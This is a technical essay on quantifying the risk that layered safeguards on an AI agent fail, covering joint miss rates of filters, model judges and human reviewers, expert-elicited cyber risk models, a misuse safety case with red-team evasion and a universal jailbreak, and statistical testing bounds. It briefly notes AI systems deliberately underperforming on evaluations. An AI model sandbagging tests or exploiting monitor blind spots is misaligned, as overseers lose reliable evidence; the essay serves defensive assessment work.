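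A Bayesian network links the parts of the model, so a higher benchmark score can raise several factors at once. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 2% chance of success, and another expects 300 with a 6% chance. If each attacker tries once, the experts expect 2 and 18 successful attacks, which average 10. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give only 200 × 0.04 = 8.

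Experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. This is enough if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues note that real attackers may take the steps in a different order or repeat them. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. For an attack with ten steps, the results are:

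| What each step's probability takes into account | Probability that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Success at all earlier steps | 17% |
| Success at the previous step only | 8% |
| Nothing | 0.1% |

The models leave out other links. More people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the models do not connect the number of attackers to the probability of success. They also do not include defenders' responses to the new threat. The formula for alternative attack routes gives no probability to routes that the analysts did not list.

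To save time, Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI would change probabilities that were already at least 85% without it. AI can raise such a probability by a factor of at most 1 / 0.85, or 1.18, so leaving one out makes little difference. But across five such steps, the omitted increases could together more than double an attack's chance of success. Screening the 100 stray passwords one at a time had the same weakness.

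### Which factor matters most

Murray and colleagues ran two sensitivity analyses on the cyber models. The first uses Shapley values to divide up the change in risk that AI causes. This differs from the Shapley effects described earlier, which divide up uncertainty. Because the model is a product, the share of each factor has a simple formula on the log scale:

share = ln(uᵢ) / Σⱼ |ln(uⱼ)|

Here uᵢ is the average value of factor i with AI divided by its average value without AI. With invented changes, the shares are:

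| Factor | Change due to AI | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1.2 | 0.18 | 13% |
| Probability of success | × 2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Damage per success | × 0.9 | −0.11 | −8% |

The total risk rises by a factor of 3.24, but the shares do not indicate the size of this increase. If every logarithm were a tenth as large, the risk would rise by only 12% and the shares would stay the same.

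No factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, and the order of the other three factors varied between scenarios. Five attack steps tended to have more influence than the rest, though in no consistent order: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and doing the final damage.

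AI raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large companies. The estimators attributed the decreases to friction that the AI tools available in October 2025 would create for skilled attackers. But part of the decrease came from the shape of the ranges. The estimates with AI were often narrower and more symmetric than those without it, which lowers the mean of a skewed distribution even if the most likely value stays the same. Narrowing the judge's range lowered the mean of P in the same way.

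The second analysis uses Borgonovo's δ, which measures how much the distribution of the total would change if the value of one factor were known. No single factor fully explained that distribution, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. This observation alone does not support that conclusion. In the running example, no single input fully explains the distribution either, but δ is 0.45 for the judge and 0.13 for each of the other layers.

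### Who supplies the estimates

The choice of who made the estimates had a large effect that neither analysis measures. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the product of the human estimates. The increase in total risk could differ between the groups by more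 than a factor of ten.

The experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range, so Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts therefore seemed to judge their own uncertainty much better than others, though the whole group could still be wrong.

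An error that affects every scenario at once would be more serious. The models assume that benchmark scores show what an AI system can do, but testers may not draw out its full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform. In the description of the method, Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such under-elicitation would dominate every other parameter if included, but they do not calculate its effect.

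As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 20% chance that under-elicitation has caused testing to understate the risk by a factor of three. If these errors are independent across nine scenarios of equal size, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total risk is 19% of its mean. If all nine scenarios share the error, the figure is 57%. This supports treating under-elicitation as a common cause, though it may not be the largest source of uncertainty, since the choice of estimators changed one result by more than a factor of ten.

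### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the company's. It describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show its AI assistant adds little to the risk that novices cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that check requests and answers, and account bans.

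The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards together and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A separate test measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer adds this time to the total. Because most of the safeguards are tested together, instead of each layer being given its own estimated miss rate, the developer does not have to assume that they fail independently.

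The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The *uplift* is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards change only p(t), by making each level of success take longer:

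p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. For example, suppose an attack needs 100 requests and a novice makes five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 60 days.

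The main text does not rank the inputs, but the formula shows how much some of them matter. Both a and D multiply the whole result, so a 10% error in either one changes the uplift by 10%. An error in only one of the two risks can have a much larger effect. If the yearly risk is 12 with the assistant and 10 without it, raising the first figure by 10% increases the uplift by 60%, from 2 to 3.2.

The effect of better safeguards depends on how many people would keep trying. Suppose half of novices would spend at least 20 days on an attack and one in eight would spend at least 60. The developer then doubles the evasion time from 40 to 80 days, so an attack takes 100 days instead of 60. If the number of people still trying halves every 20 days, 3.1% remain at 100 days and the risk falls to a quarter of its previous level. If the number declines as a power of time, which fits the two known points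 equally well, 6.6% remain and the risk falls only to about half. Varying E alone would not reveal this difference, because it comes from the shape of f(t).

Clymer and colleagues test one extreme case, in which the safeguards suddenly fail because of a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets an answer to any request. When they simulate many such deployments with their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attacks take time. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it should have enough time to fix the problem or restrict access.

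This is like calculating a layer's risk achievement worth (RAW), but it also accounts for how quickly the risk grows. It assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. A widely publicized jailbreak could lead more people to try, which would shorten the three months.

The model rests on six simplifying assumptions, such as that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Combining several conservative choices can greatly overstate the risk, as happened when all three of the company's miss rates were set to their 95th percentiles. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf".

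One paper calls its formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advises treating the results with caution if a safety case is very sensitive to the formula's details. A developer can find out whether a safety case is that sensitive only by testing it.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues cover a much wider range of harms, including indirect effects on society. Assessors look for hazards by examining a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

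Murray and colleagues give the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The conditional probabilities allow for dependence between the stages. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because advanced AI has too little history to support precise probabilities and some of the worst events have never happened.

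A sensitivity analysis that reports results in bands can miss important changes within a band. If each band covers a factor of ten, the company's P of 0.0015 and its limit of 0.002 both fall in the band from 0.001 to 0.01. Doubling the reviewer's miss rate raises P to 0.0025, which exceeds the limit but stays in the same band. Only a large change, such as a setup where the judge just flags actions, would move P to the next band.

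Bands of equal width also make it harder to rank inputs by their uncertainty. If an analyst multiplies independent probabilities with equally wide bands, the inputs tie, as the company's layers would if their ranges had equal ratios. The tie comes from the width of the bands, not from evidence about the inputs. To find out which estimate deserves more work, the assessors would have to record which inputs they know better, for example by giving them narrower bands.

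### From failed layers to harm

The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, so they do not account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading AI systems.

Using the company's P as this factor would be a mistake, because P is the probability that one harmful action gets through, and a determined attacker can try many times. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.0015 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. Halving P reduces this only to 53%. After 10,000 attempts, success is almost certain either way, so the estimated harm would hardly depend on P.

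When the threat is a persistent person, this is a good reason to measure the effort needed to evade safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues do. For accidental actions by the company's agent, P is still the right measure. Multiplying the expected number of executed actions per year by the average damage per action gives the expected yearly harm.

The same techniques work for both kinds of model. The company could draw all its miss rates from one expert at a time, as SaferAI does, or use a sudden failure of every safeguard to test how quickly it could respond. However, the rankings from one kind of model don't apply to the other. SaferAI's models begin after the safeguards have failed, so the absence of a dominant factor in them doesn't show whether the filter, the judge or the reviewer matters most.

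Jackson and colleagues describe another approach that includes both. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a defined risk threshold, with protective measures and other defences as variables. An analyst could then estimate directly how much a safeguard changes the risk of harm. Like other Bayesian networks, the model needs many probabilities and leaves out feedback, in this case between attackers and defenders.

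### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers of the most advanced models to both estimate and model risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modelling methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues, the Code does not define these and experts have not agreed on what they are.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

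Jackson and colleagues find that such rules largely leave the details of risk assessment open. A requirement to assess risk therefore does not specify whether a developer should calculate the probability that its safeguards fail, or whether it should test which assumptions that probability depends on.

Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and the company adds protections when a model reaches one. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds do not measure risk, so they cannot show how much the protections reduce it or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier training goes further but does not require a full safety case.

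### The case against numbers

One objection to detailed models is that they create false precision. At the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with so little data. A more detailed model needs more estimates and more assumptions about how they depend on each other. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

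Experts are also a limited substitute for data if they share the same mistakes. By the formula Kohli used for model judges, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts. Simulated experts played by a single model probably share even more mistakes. Their estimates could also be circular, because the model producing them may resemble the system being assessed.

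The modellers reply that decisions about AI involve estimates of risk anyway, and that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. Two experts may both call an effect "significant" when one means 20% and the other tenfold. Numbers are also easier to check against events. If a model predicts ten times more damage and no increase appears, its developers know to review it.

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their current results are accurate. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions without further validation, but recommend using the results to make comparisons and set priorities. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

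Those are reasonable defences of building the models, but using the models only for comparisons does not solve every problem, because a model can compare only the options it contains. For three identical layers with a common cause of failure, reducing that cause was far more effective than improving any single layer. A model that assumed the layers failed independently would not have included reducing the common cause as an option.

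Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but rank the same protection as most helpful, that is evidence for choosing it. The evidence is weaker if the models share an assumption. For example, every model that multiplies the company's three miss rates will give a joint miss rate of 0.001.

Incomplete coverage is harder to overcome. Each model covers a few of very many scenarios, so workshop participants thought many current methods in effect give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high and help compare protections, but a safety case needs an upper bound because it has to show that the risk is below a limit.

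There is also no good way yet to validate the results, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. Workshop participants proposed sensitivity analysis as a partial check. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance with different experts, the model is at least consistent. Jackson and colleagues add that this does not show that a model matches reality. The company's fault tree passes the second test because its three layers have equal criticality whatever miss rates the experts choose, but the tree is still wrong if the layers miss the same actions.

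Experiments could test parts of a model. In an *uplift study*, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. Modelers can then check the result against the experts' estimate for that step. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin. They also tested their review process by changing three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is weak evidence because there was only one reviewer, but an AI developer could easily repeat the test with the inputs to its own safety case.

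## How much evidence the decisive inputs need

To turn a ranking of inputs into a testing plan, the company needs to know how many test actions each estimate takes and whether a better estimate could change its decision.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose all three layers examine n harmful actions and never miss the same one. If the true joint miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

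(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 test actions without a joint miss support a rate of at most 0.001, and supporting a rate of 0.00001 takes about 300,000. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one joint miss and to 6.3 after two. Yang's 560 harmful actions were too few for the equivalence test to rule out dependence, and could at best have supported a joint miss rate of 0.0054.

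A system that meets the claim can easily fail this test. If the company's layers are independent, their joint miss rate is 0.001, and they have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 actions without a joint miss. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a true joint miss rate about 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

A system that only just meets its limit therefore needs a longer test that allows for some failures. If P is really 0.0015, the company would need about 45,000 actions to have an 80% chance of showing that P is below 0.002.

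### Independent and representative tests

The bound assumes that a failure on one test doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. When failures are rare, their formula for a run without failures gives a bound of roughly

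p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, 3,000 tests count as only 300, and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.01. This could happen if a red team wrote ten phrasings of each of 300 harmful actions and the layers treated all ten alike.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that they believed the effect of assuming independence was negligible when failures are rare, but they called for further study. Salako and Zhao later found that the assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method lets an assessor express doubt about independence as a probability and include it in the calculation.

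The tests also have to resemble real use. The company's agent proposes about ten harmful actions a year, so somebody has to write almost all the test actions, and the bound applies only to actions like the ones they write. Dong and colleagues separate testing that estimates reliability from testing that looks for faults. A red team that searches for a joint miss and finds none provides useful evidence, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply to its attempts because the team didn't draw them at random from the actions that occur in use.

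### Which layers to test together

The company can test each layer alone, test the whole stack, or test a later layer on the actions that the earlier ones missed. Collecting 100 misses gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10%, and takes the following number of harmful actions:

| Test | Actions needed for 100 misses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | 1,000 for A, 2,000 for B, 500 for C | Whether the misses coincide |
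| All three layers together | 100,000 if independent, 5,100 if some actions are hard for all three | Which layer to improve |
| A and B together | 20,000 if independent, 3,300 if their joint miss rate is 0.0302 | How C handles the actions that both missed |

Testing the layers separately looks cheapest, but the result is useful only if the miss rates multiply. The third test leads to a better design, because the company can give the joint misses of A and B to the reviewer:

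P(all miss) = P(A and B miss) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Suppose each review takes three minutes. Reviewing all 20,000 actions would take 1,000 hours, while reviewing only the 100 joint misses would take five. If the reviewer misses 20 of the 100, the 95% interval for C's miss rate on these actions runs from 0.13 to 0.29. If the same actions are hard for the reviewer too, at the rates used earlier, the reviewer would be expected to miss about 65, so 100 reviews are enough to tell the two cases apart.

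The company should mix the 100 actions with many harmless ones, because a reviewer who knows that every action in the batch is harmful will catch more of them than they would in ordinary work.

The company can also reduce the judge's work by running the filter on all 20,000 actions and passing the judge only the 2,000 that the filter misses. This gives the company the judge's miss rate on the filter's misses, which the calculation needs, but not the judge's overall miss rate.

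### When a better estimate changes nothing

An uncertain input is worth measuring only if the result could change what the company does. The *expected value of partial perfect information*, or EVPPI, puts a price on this:

EVPPI(x) = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after learning x

The information is "partial" because the company learns the value of only one input, and "perfect" because it learns that value exactly. A real test leaves some uncertainty, so EVPPI is the most that a test of that input alone could be worth.

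Suppose each harmful action that executes costs the company $1 million. With ten proposals a year, running the agent has an expected cost of $10 million × P. If the agent's work is worth $20,000 a year, running the agent is better than stopping it only when P is below 0.002, the company's limit.

With the ranges from the Monte Carlo example and independent layers, the mean of P is 0.0024, so the company should stop using the agent. If it could learn the judge's true miss rate first, it would keep the agent whenever that rate turned out to be below about 0.063. The value of learning each miss rate depends heavily on what the agent's work is worth:

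| Value of the agent's work per year | EVPPI of the judge's miss rate | EVPPI of the filter's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $4,500 | $1,200 |
| $100,000 | $700 | almost $0 |

The judge accounts for 73% of the log-scale variance in every row. In the first row, the bypass alone costs $5,000 a year, so the company should stop using the agent however good the judge is. In the last row, it should keep the agent unless the judge misses about 40% of harmful actions, which is very unlikely. The variance share doesn't reflect these differences because it doesn't include the alternatives or their costs.

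### Testing the judge or the dependence

The variance ranking implies that the company should test the judge first. Suppose testing halves the log-scale uncertainty of the judge's miss rate and leaves the median at 0.05. The ratio of abc's 95th percentile to its median then falls from 6.6 to 3.6, but the chance that P exceeds 0.002 falls only from 36% to 30%.

That simulation does not vary the dependence between the filter and the judge, so the dependence has a variance share of zero. But if their joint miss rate is 0.0302 instead of 0.005, P at the median miss rates rises from 0.0015 to 0.0065. If the joint rate is about six times the product of their individual miss rates throughout the ranges, the chance that P exceeds the limit rises from 36% to 89%.

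A sample of 500 harmful actions is enough to tell these two cases apart. The filter and the judge should both miss two or three of them if their misses are independent, and about 15 if the joint miss rate is 0.0302. If the company treats eight or more joint misses as a sign of dependence, it will be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case.

The company can do both tests with the same 500 actions, as long as it runs both layers on every action and keeps the individual verdicts. The judge should miss about 25 of these actions, and four misses would be enough to halve the uncertainty in its miss rate, because the relative error of a miss rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of misses.

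If the first 500 actions show strong dependence, the company can stop testing and redesign a layer. If they don't, weaker dependence could still break the limit. With an independent reviewer, P reaches 0.002 when the joint miss rate of the filter and the judge is 0.0075. If the true joint miss rate is 0.005, the company needs to test roughly 6,500 actions to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.0075.

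### Very low failure rates

For much lower failure rates, testing alone becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take about ten billion hours of operation, which is 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

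Each version in a redundant system fails more often than the whole system, so its failure rate takes less testing to measure. Multiplying the versions' rates gives the system's rate only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that even a very long test can miss their dependence. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The tester might then conclude that the versions are independent and claim a rate about a thousand times too low.

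Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they give

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. To claim a median of a million hours after such a test, the observer must have believed almost as much before it began.

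The company's agent is an easier case because its demands are rare. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates if they can test a system much faster than it operates. At ten harmful proposals a year, aviation's target of one failure per billion hours corresponds to about 9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, and demonstrating that rate takes 3.4 million tests without a failure. The filter and the judge could probably process that many actions, but a human reviewer could not.

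In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about whether the test equipment works and whether the expected answers are correct may now limit what these tests can show. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, although others often cite them for one.

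Labels are a weak point in tests of AI safeguards. In one of Yang's three sets of actions, an independent annotator disagreed with 31 of the 224 original labels, and the set's creators discarded those cases. If one test action in 1,000 is harmless but labelled "harmful", all the layers may correctly allow it, and the test will then record a joint miss rate of 0.001 even for a perfect stack.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

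A Bayesian assessor normally must specify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on this prior, and even one that looks neutral adds unjustified assumptions. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

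Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to systems with machine learning, which can be expected to fail occasionally. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate meets an ambitious goal, ε. For a looser claim that the rate is below p, their result for tests without failures gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

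at 95% confidence. For the company's joint miss rate, with a claim of 0.001 and a goal of 0.0001, the required number of tests is:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Tests without a joint miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound requires 3,000 failure-free trials regardless of prior confidence. In the original example, about fatalities per mile in self-driving cars, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method needs 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

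The saving is justified only if good evidence supports the prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing that confidence, for cars, on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A company could make a similar argument for a storage guard that blocks all deletions, but 90% confidence in a stack of model judges would be hard to defend. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however many tests the system passes.

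A single failure can greatly increase the amount of evidence needed. If one fatality occurs, supporting one claim about fatalities requires 243 million miles of driving under the classical method, and 3.9 billion under the conservative method even with 90% prior confidence.

No single prior is the most cautious for every claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the miss rate may be too optimistic about the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to repeat the calculation.

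### When old evidence stops counting

All these bounds apply to a fixed system in a fixed environment. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also calculate how much evidence carries over to a new version, given a confidence φ that it is at least as safe as the old one.

Suppose the company started with 90% confidence in its goal, and its old stack passed 830 tests without a joint miss. If φ is 100%, the new stack needs no further tests. It needs about 240 if φ is 99%, and about 2,190 if φ is 80%. The last figure is higher than the original 830 because 80% confidence in "no worse than before" is weaker than 90% confidence in a demanding goal. If φ is 10% or less, no number of tests is enough, and the company needs other evidence about the new stack.

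Repairs count as changes too. If the company adds a rule to catch a joint miss it has found, the rule might introduce another fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to gain high confidence in such a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The action that prompted the rule is also no longer a fair test of the filter.

If a change in use only makes the agent propose hard actions more often, the company can still recalculate P with the new mix of actions. But if the agent gets access to a new system and proposes kinds of action that no test included, the old results provide almost no evidence about those actions.

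The company may not even know a change has occurred. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a model version that Yang had not requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the field in the response that named the model. The company should record the model version with every verdict, in tests and in use, and check that the versions match before it counts the tests as evidence.
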